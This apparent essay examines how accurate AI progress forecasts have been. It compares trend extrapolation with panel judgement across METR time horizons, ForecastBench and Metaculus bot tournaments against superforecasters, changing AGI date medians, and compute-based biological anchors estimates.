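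For some AI questions, it is unclear what the trend rule would have predicted. The best MATH score rose from 6.9% in August 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, just as the XPT was starting. Extending that rise in percentage points gives an impossible score of about 150% by June 2024, while extending it in log-odds gives more than 99%. The forecast can therefore depend heavily on the choice of scale and starting date.

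### Choosing which trend to extend

METR's time horizons show how much the starting date matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes. If horizons double every d days, the horizon t days later is

60 minutes × 2^(t/d)

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. METR's longer-run doubling time of 207 days predicts a horizon of about 190 minutes, and the 89-day doubling time it found for models since 2024 predicts about 890 minutes. The model's measured horizon was 719 minutes, so the estimate from the slower trend was too low by a factor of nearly four and the estimate from the faster trend was about 24% too high.

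But nobody could have used the 89-day rate in February 2025, because METR fitted it partly to models that came out over the following year. The rate therefore already includes some of the growth it seems to predict. METR also revised its method in March 2026, so the rate and the later measurement may not be fully comparable.

A forecaster in early 2025 could see a long history of slower growth and, in a few recent models, signs of faster growth. If she had guessed both rates correctly and averaged them, she would have predicted about 410 minutes, still 43% too low. Todd describes hedging this way in his own forecasts. To do better, she needed a reason to believe the speed-up would last, such as a view about how much further reasoning models could improve. The data could not provide that reason, because a few points above an old trend look much the same whether they mark a new trend or a temporary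 jump.

### AI 2027, a scenario built on trends

AI 2027 also extended trends, but it expected progress to accelerate as AI systems took over more of AI research. The AI 2027 team later graded its own predictions and judged that AI had progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Its later grading put the pace at 70% to 90%.

A pace of 65% means that AI made about 65% of the progress that the scenario predicted for the period. At that pace, a development that the scenario placed two years away would take a little over three years. At 90%, it would take just under 27 months. By this measure, the scenario overestimated the speed of progress, while most panels underestimated it in their benchmark forecasts. The scenario's error was smaller than those of many panels.

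The authors graded their own predictions, and the grades depend on how they chose which predictions to include, how they weighed a test score against a statement about what companies would do, and what they took "pace" to mean for predictions without a number. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. AI 2027 was too slow on revenue, for example. Its figure for the leading company in September 2026 was well below what Anthropic was earning. An independent grader using the same evidence could reasonably reach a different percentage.

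### Predicting when AI would match superforecasters

A better-documented comparison between a fitted line and a panel's forecasts concerns how well AI itself can forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests how well language models predict real events. Every two weeks it sets 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia pages. An example is whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month. The other half are "market questions", which come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and include whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030.

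A group of superforecasters answered one round of questions in July 2024. The latest models answer different questions, so the institute adjusts everyone's Brier scores for difficulty. The adjustment reduces the penalty for doing badly on hard questions and the credit for doing well on easy ones.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), reported a score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. Lower scores are better, and the leading models' scores had been improving by about 0.016 a year. A linear extension of that trend reached the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

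People who relied on judgement gave a much wider range of answers. Bastani and colleagues mention a podcast on which Nate Silver, an election forecaster, said AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. LEAP's panellists mostly fell between these two estimates. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median forecasts the institute published in February 2026 for when AI would beat the superforecasters' score: 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public.

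In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The table compares the October projections with those in the institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, and with the results.

| Questions | Projected parity, October 2025 | Projected parity, later update | Result |
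|---|---|---|---|
| All | November 2026 | November 2026 | Probable parity by July 2026 |
| Dataset | June 2026 | June 2026 | AI matched superforecasters in May 2026 |
| Market | March 2026 | August 2026 | One AI system ranked higher by July 2026 |

The projected date for parity on all questions is later than the date for either question type alone, probably because different models led on each type. OpenAI's o3 did best on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 did best on market questions, but overall parity requires one system to do well on both.

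The fitted line appears to have been closer than any of the panel's medians. However, LEAP asked when AI would beat the superforecasters, which is harder than matching them, so the July result does not prove the 2028 forecast wrong. The projection's interval was also wide, and any result from late 2025 to the start of 2028 would have counted as a success.

The line may also have been right partly by luck. It was fitted to language models that used simple prompts and could not read the news. The best system in July, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Language models working alone might have taken longer to reach parity, so outside developers' improvements may have made up for slower progress in the models themselves.

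*Forecasting AI Forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an earlier ForecastBench estimate, extrapolated from training compute, that models would match superforecasters at about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The 95% interval ran from 9.7 × 10^25 to 8.65 × 10^28 FLOP, a factor of nearly 900. Compute growing fivefold a year would take more than four years to cross that range. Nobody outside the companies can check the central estimate, because there is so little compute data for recent models.

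### Objections to the claim of parity

The institute's test gave Cassi AI's system a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were about 0.15. The test therefore didn't find a difference in accuracy, but its results are compatible with a modest human lead as well as with equality.

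In *Not So Fast* (July 2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. It said the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research by the Good Judgment Project found that teams are more accurate than individuals. It also argued that some of the market questions can be settled from sports databases or climate records, unlike the novel problems with little data that decision-makers bring to the company. Good Judgment had also complained that ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions.

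The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute accepts the first of these points. It warns that comparisons of new models with 2024 forecasts become less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

A different problem, raised by one LEAP panellist, is that developers enter new systems every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the superforecasters by chance, even if none is really better. The date of the first success will therefore tend to be too early. A fairer test would score one system, chosen beforehand, only on new questions.

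Good Judgment's most serious objection is that a model can score well on market questions by copying, without doing any forecasting. In ForecastBench's main competition, models are given a recent price or crowd forecast from each market question's source site. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 had mostly repeated it. The correlation between its forecasts and the prices was 0.994, and the two were identical on 26 of 122 questions.

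This makes the market price another simple rule to beat, like "no change" or the trend. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting the price unaltered. The calculation uses ForecastBench's published index:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Always answering 50% scores 50 on this index, and perfect forecasts score 100.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
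|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, as shown to forecasters | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the institute's own models were barely more accurate than always answering 50%. With the price, they did much better, but they would have done better still by copying it exactly. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after allowing for the number of tests.

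The count of 442 is slightly unfair to the forecasters because ForecastBench's scoring uses the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days after the price they saw. Some of the 442 may have improved on the older price but still lost to the newer one, which reflected later news.

Dominus also tested Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters separately, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Cassi AI's system beat the price with a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters did so with a p-value of 0.017. Testing them separately is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start. But the institute drew attention to Cassi AI because it was leading on largely the same questions, so its p-value probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

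The superforecasters also had the market price, and at least one wrote that it looked about right. Their median forecast still scored better, with a Brier score of 0.083 compared with 0.100 for the price. This suggests that skilled people can improve on a good baseline, although only 57 of their market questions had resolved. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting company Vaticinus Research, uses 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It finds that leading language models add almost no information to the price and that superforecasters add far more. However, its human evidence comes from the same 2024 round, so it does not independently confirm the superforecasters' advantage.

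Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI forecasting system was about as accurate as the market, but it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but the superforecasters' advantage was tiny, because a 92% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0064, compared with 0 for a forecast of 100%. It would take many such decisions to tell whether the superforecasters had better judgement or were overconfident and lucky.

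### Metaculus's bots and Pro Forecasters

Metaculus's FutureEval competition avoids some of these problems. Metaculus's Pro Forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions in the same week. The bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts, and the Pros can discuss each question among themselves, as Good Judgment thinks forecasters should. Some questions are yes-or-no, while others ask for a number or a choice among several options.

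In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions that counted, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only the questions that the Pros did not answer, so luck on the shared questions could not help a bot get onto the team. It then combined each team's forecasts and compared them. When an event happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

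If the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 70%, the bots score −15.4. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the full series.

| Tournament | Bots' average score against Pros | Were the Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
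| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Extending the trend would have failed badly here. A straight line through the first four results falls to about −30 by spring 2026, and assuming no change from the latest result gives −20. The actual score was −1.25. Anyone who expected AI to keep getting better at forecasting would have been closer than either rule.

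The first four scores were too noisy to support a trend. Each had a margin of error of around ten points, so all four are consistent with a constant gap of about 14 points. ForecastBench's series was smoother because it compares many models on many more questions. Someone who wanted to predict AI's forecasting skill in mid-2025 could have found a rising line in one dataset and a falling line in the other.

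Part of the improvement came from the software that developers build around the models. In the second quarter of 2025, a bot that gave OpenAI's o3 a single prompt came second out of 96. By spring 2026, the best single-prompt bot ranked 18th out of 173, behind bots that did more research or combined several models. Metaculus noticed a clear change in how well models used such software from autumn 2025, after the period covered by the first four results.

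In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander used a different Metaculus series to predict when AI would catch up with the top Pros. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he extended the trend for language models working alone, then added nine months of progress to allow for the extra software in the best systems. He estimated that the best AI scored about 31 points, compared with 36 for the top Pros, and would reach parity in about six months. The nine-month allowance was a judgement made about nine months earlier, and several people in the field told Alexander it was too small.

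The bots nearly matched the Pros in summer, before the date Alexander had forecast, but only when Metaculus compared teams. Wilson reports that the Pro team's lead of 0.26 points was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten individual Pros still beat every bot, down from nine of the ten in spring, as Wilson had reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Alexander's forecast compared the best AI systems with the best people, so it could still prove right.

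A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, much worse than the top ten. Weak bots can pull a median away from the right answer, and many bots use the same few language models, so they may make the same errors.

The comparison is biased in both directions. Bots forecast in the last 90 minutes before a question closed, while Pros had three days, so a Pro who answered on the first day and never came back was working from older news. But the Pros, unlike the bots, could pool their knowledge in the comments. All the questions resolved within a few months, so the results show little about forecasts made years ahead.

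*Not So Fast* cites Metaculus's earlier results as evidence that people were still beating AIs "by a large margin". That was true of the tournaments up to mid-2025, but the spring and summer results do not support it. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI also won the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. With hundreds of entrants, luck strongly influences who comes first, and the forecaster Robert de Neufville compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

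Results from live questions are still better evidence than most earlier claims that AI had caught up. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, several papers had claimed that language models beat top forecasters, but tested them on questions that had already been resolved. A model tested this way may have seen the answer in its training data or found it in a search.

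### What judgement might add

De Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), he says he has changed his mind and now thinks subjective judgement matters less. People often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. It can look up how often similar events have happened and base almost every part of a forecast on those figures. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has an interest in this conclusion, and Good Judgment has an interest in the opposite one.

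Warren Hatch of Good Judgment argues that people keep an advantage when data are scarce and conditions are changing, because machines rely on past data. Fitted trend lines also rely on past data, which become less useful as conditions change, and the first four FutureEval results are a good example. But changing conditions do not make human judgement more reliable. The XPT's forecasters did not foresee how quickly benchmark scores would rise, and most of LEAP's panellists expected AI to become a good forecaster years later than the trend implied.

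People may have a clearer advantage on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. A fitted line cannot answer these without a causal model. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters, and the institute was preparing a new test.

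## Forecast dates for general AI and their link to compute

The most widely quoted AI forecasts predict when general AI will arrive. They are also the hardest to check, because the main questions are still open and forecasters define general AI differently.

### How a date differs from a quantity

A forecast of the best benchmark score on a given day can prove too high or too low once that day arrives. Until an event happens, however, a forecast of its date can prove too early but not too late. A 2020 prediction that a system would meet Metaculus's criteria for general AI by 2025 has already failed, but a prediction of 2080 can't prove too late until a system meets them.

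General AI may never arrive. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 2.3% chance that the first "weakly general" AI would come after 2200. A few forecasts that late would make the average date much later, so platforms report the median.

Turning a trend into a date takes a threshold as well as a growth rate. If a quantity now stands at C and grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches a threshold R after

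years = ln(R / C) / ln(g)

Nobody has measured the threshold for general AI. A hundredfold error in the threshold moves the forecast date by less than three years if the quantity grows fivefold a year, but by more than 11 years if it grows 1.5-fold a year.

### Metaculus's two questions

A Metaculus user, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, asked when a single system would be able to do four things:

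- converse in text well enough to win the silver Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges tried to tell programs from people
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to interpret
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university admissions test, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
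- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all its rooms after less than 100 hours of play

Metaculus originally titled its question on weakly general AI *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. The site first used the tests that now define weakly general AI to define AGI.

Metaculus followed that August with a harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* (2020). The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and ask questions meant to expose a machine. It must also assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari, average at least 90% on MMLU with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. A public demonstration or a credible statement by the developer can settle the question. If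 people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it.

The table shows both medians over time. The early figures come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, and their dates are approximate. The newest figures are from Metaculus in late October 2026.

| When people forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
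|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2051 | about 2070 |
| About 2022 | – | mid-2057 |
| About 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| 20 October 2025 | 9 May 2027 | October 2033 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

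In less than 11 months between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast date for weak AI moved 16 months later. AI systems improved quickly over the same period, with the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rising by about 12 points. The median date then moved earlier by almost a year in three months.

### Why a good forecast should not drift

If a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance and expects to say 50% next month, she already has a reason to say 50%. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

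P(today) = E[P(tomorrow)]

A forecast that follows this rule still moves, often by a lot, but nobody can tell from its past which way it will move next.

The rule averages over every outcome, including the one in which the event happens. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, so its expected date is ten years away. There is a 90% chance that the first year passes without the event, which moves the expected date one year later, and a 10% chance that the event happens that year, nine years before its expected date. These changes average to zero, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. But anyone looking at a question that is still open sees only the cases in which the date moved later.

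This may account for the whole of the shift up to July 2026. In August 2025 the crowd put 25% of its probability before 9 January 2026, 50% before 19 April 2027 and 75% before 5 June 2030. Linear interpolation between those points puts about 36% before 26 July 2026. Someone who held that forecast and learned only that no system had qualified by then would discard the 36% and split the remaining 64% in half, which puts the new median at the 68th percentile of the old forecast, or about mid-2029. The crowd's actual median was August 2028, so it seems to have taken the year's progress as evidence for an earlier date, though not by enough to offset the time that had passed.

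The calculation is rough. It also assumes that no system has qualified if a question is still open, but some forecasters may have thought that one already had and that nobody had tested it.

Expressing forecasts as dates also makes changes of opinion look larger than they are. Between the median and the upper quartile of the August 2025 forecast, one percentage point of probability covered about 46 days on average. At that rate, a shift of 16 months corresponds to about 11 points, and a change of that size in a benchmark forecast, such as from 50% to 39%, would attract little notice.

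### Criteria, forecasters and disagreement

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median date for general AI moved a year earlier, while the median for weak AI moved later. If forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI progress, both dates should have moved later. Some of the difference arises because passing time rules out the earliest dates, which make up more of a forecast centred on 2027 than of one centred on 2033. The rest probably comes from the weak-AI criteria.

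Those criteria are hard to meet for reasons unrelated to a model's ability. Nobody has held the Loebner contest since 2019. Developers train language models on much of the public web, so they would struggle to show that a model had seen fewer than ten SAT exams. Companies also have little to gain from proving that their models can explore an old video game within 100 hours.

The October 2026 forecast also fits this explanation. The middle half of its range began on 23 September 2026, a month before the forecast date, so the crowd gave at least a one-in-four chance to dates that had already passed. Either many forecasters believed that an existing system would qualify if tested, or many had not revisited their forecasts.

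Another possibility is that different people were forecasting. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that an aggregate can move even if no one changes their mind. The weak-AI question had 1,674 forecasters in August 2025 and about 1,800 in October 2026, so newcomers were a small share of the total. But the community prediction gives recent forecasts more weight, and the totals don't show who updated. Users added 52 comments in the eight months to June 2026 and 65 in the next four, which suggests that more people returned to the question shortly before or during the period when its median fell.

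Metaculus also lets users vote on factors that might affect the answer, but these factors do little to explain the changes. In October 2025, the two with the most votes were a Chinese attack on Taiwan and an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna.

The visualization avoids the problem of changing crowds by following named people who have published at least two dated forecasts. During 2025, most of those who updated moved their dates later, including Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier. Metaculus's weak-AI median was by then moving later, which is further evidence against growing pessimism as the cause.

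The visualization's author chose whom to include, accepted definitions of AGI that only loosely match, and estimated some of the uncertainty ranges. The forecasters also react to the same new models and read one another's work, so the changes to their forecasts in early 2026 amount to little more than one independent observation.

Genuine disagreement explains why the forecasts span such a wide range better than it explains why they have changed over time. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AGI, and can do so even when they agree about benchmarks. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031 at one point, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take several decades. They disagree about how much benchmark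 scores reveal about general AI, a crucial difference that no benchmark result will settle.

The general AI forecast has narrowed. Its middle half covered nearly 17 years in October 2025, and a year later it covered about 8.5. This could be because forecasters now agree more, because each is more certain, or both.

The weak-AI median fell by about 25 years between 2020 and 2023. The crowd may have been slow to react, or it may have been well informed and received very surprising news. A single forecast history is not enough to tell which, or to judge whether the crowd forecasts well. That would require many separate questions and a check of whether earlier moves predicted later ones.

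### Other definitions and other dates

LEAP's date is much later. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

These medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so they are not directly comparable with Metaculus's dates. Experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. Together, these imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the experts' unconditional median must be later than 2050.

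*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean analysis of whether anyone will be able to score AGI predictions, compares LEAP with two other sources. The table adds the Metaculus questions.

| Forecast | What counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | No definition | 2027 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI, October 2026 | Four tests, including a video game | September 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI that can replace the human coders at an AI company | 2028 |
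| Metaculus, general AI, October 2026 | Long Turing test, model assembly, exam questions and programming | November 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Better than top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of people | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | As above | 2050, if before 2100 |

Investor Nathan Benaich's State of AI Report scores its own predictions each year. It rated two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Lee objects to "AGI 2027" because nobody can score it without a definition.

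LEAP's definition is harder to meet than Metaculus's in most respects, although it requires no physical skill. A system could pass every Metaculus test and still be worse than a good lawyer or engineer at most of their work, or cost too much to replace them. LEAP's question also depends on most of a panel agreeing, which may happen years after a system first meets the definition.

When LEAP ran its survey, Metaculus's median date for general AI was about 2033, some 17 years before the LEAP experts' date. Different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. Sarma and colleagues report that changing how a survey frames its question can shift the forecast date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. The two groups of forecasters also differ, since LEAP recruits and pays specialists while anyone can forecast on Metaculus.

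Prediction markets don't settle the question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* copies Metaculus's criteria and has shown an expected year of 2036. This is an average, so the chance of a very late arrival pulls it later than a median, and the market is small and uses play money. *Forecasting AGI* discusses other Manifold markets that define AGI as the ability to perform any intellectual task a person can. It considers this definition closer to the usual meaning than Metaculus's list of tests, but the definition leaves far more to the judgement of whoever resolves the market.

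Sarma and colleagues also mention leaders of AI companies who expect AGI within one to four years. According to Todd, reading such leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have given good forecasts recently. Extending the AGI forecast by up to the same factor of three gives a range of one to 12 years. But Todd's rule comes from developments that were already close, and may not hold for AGI.

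### Biological anchors with the XPT's inputs

Forecasters can link dates to compute by estimating how much compute general AI would need and when somebody could afford that much. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as the biological anchors model, does this for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did.

Cotra starts with the compute needed to train such a system using the methods of 2020. Nobody knows this figure, so she takes six reference points from biology. They include the computation a human brain performs while growing up and the computation of all the animal brains in evolutionary history. Combining them gives a probability distribution that covers many orders of magnitude. She then projects how much compute the largest training run will have:

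effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency

The probability that enough compute is available by a given year is the share of the distribution at or below that amount.

Because the distribution is wide, the forecast date depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If the requirement were equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude between 10^28 and 10^38 FLOP, each tenfold increase in effective compute would add ten percentage points to the probability that the requirement had been met. Cotra's assumptions about spending and prices alone imply a tenfold increase about every four years, while the XPT superforecasters' medians imply one about every nine years.

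Hadshar replaced Cotra's inputs with the XPT forecasts and kept the rest of the model. The table compares the rates of change.

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute needed for the same result halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Cotra's figure of 2.5 years for spending is an average of a faster rate before 2040 and a slower one afterwards. The superforecasters expected faster progress in algorithms than Cotra did, but their question was about image classification, a narrow task on which she expects efficiency to improve more easily. Hadshar found that adjusting for this made little difference to the result.

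Differences in assumed spending mattered most. Cotra assumed spending of $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years, which reaches about $180 billion in 2040. The XPT medians imply about $130 million that year, less than a thousandth as much. The next table gives the model's probability that enough compute will be available by each date.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
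| Cotra's best guess, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| XPT, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| XPT, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| XPT, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The aggressive and conservative rows use the ends of the 90% interval around the superforecasters' median, so they do not cover the full range of individual opinions. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040.

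The forty-year difference between 2050 and 2090 therefore comes largely from the superforecasters' forecast of spending, which has already proved far too low. Using the measured growth in spending would bring the date forward, but such growth could not last long. Cotra's ceiling on spending, 1% of the largest national economy, is about $300 billion for the United States today. If the most expensive run of 2025 cost around $700 million and costs keep rising 2.4-fold a year, spending would reach that ceiling in about 2032. After that, the date would depend on prices, algorithms and the original guess about how much compute is needed. There is no XPT forecast of the compute needed.

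The superforecasters also did not believe the date that their own inputs produced. The model gave a 35% chance of enough compute for transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked directly, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by then. The survey defined this as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Most of that disagreement would have remained even with a perfect forecast of compute.

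The superforecasters' direct answers were also inconsistent. They gave a 3.75% chance of such growth by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, although the later deadline includes the earlier one. Experts made the same error, giving 16% for 2070 and 10% for 2100. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at half or more, yet 38% agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072. Two extra years cannot explain that difference, so it is probably due to the format of the question.

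### The largest training run before explosive growth

A Metaculus question links compute to economic change more directly. It asks how much compute the largest training run will have used before gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, grows by more than 30% in a year. In early June 2026 the median forecast was 5.5 × 10^30 FLOP, 11,000 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

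Only eight people had forecast by June, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 4.1 × 10^28 to 1.1 × 10^39 FLOP, a span of more than ten orders of magnitude. Eleven months earlier, with seven forecasters, the Metaculus median was 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP. By July, one more person had joined and the median had dropped from its June level to 1.9 × 10^30 FLOP, according to Metaculus' *How many FLOP will be used in the largest ML training run*.

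The table shows when the largest training run would reach each of these medians at three annual growth rates, starting from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025. Fivefold growth is the recent trend for the largest language models. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, and forecasters on another Metaculus question expected 1.6-fold annual growth up to 2030.

| Annual growth | 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^30 FLOP | 5.5 × 10^30 FLOP |
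|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
| 2.5 times | 2031 | 2034 | 2035 |
| 1.6 times | 2037 | 2043 | 2045 |

Compute would reach the crowd's June 2026 median in 5.8 years at fivefold annual growth and in just over ten years at 2.5-fold. The growth rate affects the date more than the change in the median does. At fivefold growth, the median's 37-fold rise between July 2025 and June 2026 delays the date by just over two years.

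Fivefold annual growth may be too fast to assume. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined supplies of chips and electricity and concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. To reach that figure at the end of 2030, training compute would have to grow about threefold a year from Grok 4. At that rate, the largest run would pass 5.5 × 10^30 FLOP in early 2034.

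Metaculus's own dates are later. Its question *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) had a median of June 2039 in June 2026, from 174 forecasters. The dates are later still for the condition in the FLOP question: Metaculus's *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) has shown a median of January 2055, and a February 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gives October 2059.

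These forecasts are consistent only if growth in compute slows a great deal. The largest run would have to grow about 1.9-fold a year from Grok 4 to reach 5.5 × 10^30 FLOP in June 2039, and only 1.3-fold a year to reach it in October 2059. Some of the crowd may expect such a slowdown, but the simpler explanation is that different groups, one of eight people and one of more than a hundred, answered the questions without comparing them.

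The FLOP figure is also not an estimate of the compute transformative AI requires, because the question is how large the biggest training run will have been, whether or not that run produced the system behind the growth. Suppose a model trained with 10^29 FLOP were enough to transform the economy, but companies needed three years to build the factories and robots that raised output by 30%. If training compute grew fivefold a year in the meantime, the answer would be 1.25 × 10^31 FLOP, 125 times the requirement. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute needed over time, so the amount sufficient in 2035 may be far less than in 2026.

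The figure could also understate the compute needed for rapid growth, which might depend less on one huge training run than on running millions of copies of a model. The question does not count the compute used to run those copies. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the figure as the threshold for general AI, even if thousands of people had forecast it.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

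Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, and accuracy over two or three years may not help in choosing between long-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Therefore, neither the forecasters who worried most about the long run nor those who worried least could claim the better record. This result concerns risks rather than dates for AGI, but a superforecaster's record on questions that resolved by 2025 is also little help in deciding whether to prefer her date for AGI to an expert's.

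The tournament could have missed a real link between forecasting skill and long-run beliefs. Participants' scores were close together, and 38 questions measure skill poorly, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Suppose the true correlation were 0.3, and 30% of the variation in scores reflected skill while the rest was luck. The observed correlation would average 0.3 × √0.3 = 0.16. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the tournament would have missed the link nearly half the time.

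The same gap exists for AI forecasters. A program that forecasts next month's events well has no more of a track record on AGI than a person does. Astral Codex Ten notes that researchers still need to learn how far AI systems' success on ordinary forecasting questions carries over to other kinds.

The XPT's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Others cover American spending on computing research and labor force participation in rich countries. The institute plans to test whether people who forecast accurately over five to eight years hold different views about the long term. If AGI arrives before 2030, as Metaculus's median for the weaker definition implies, the results will come too late to help anyone choose between the forecasts.
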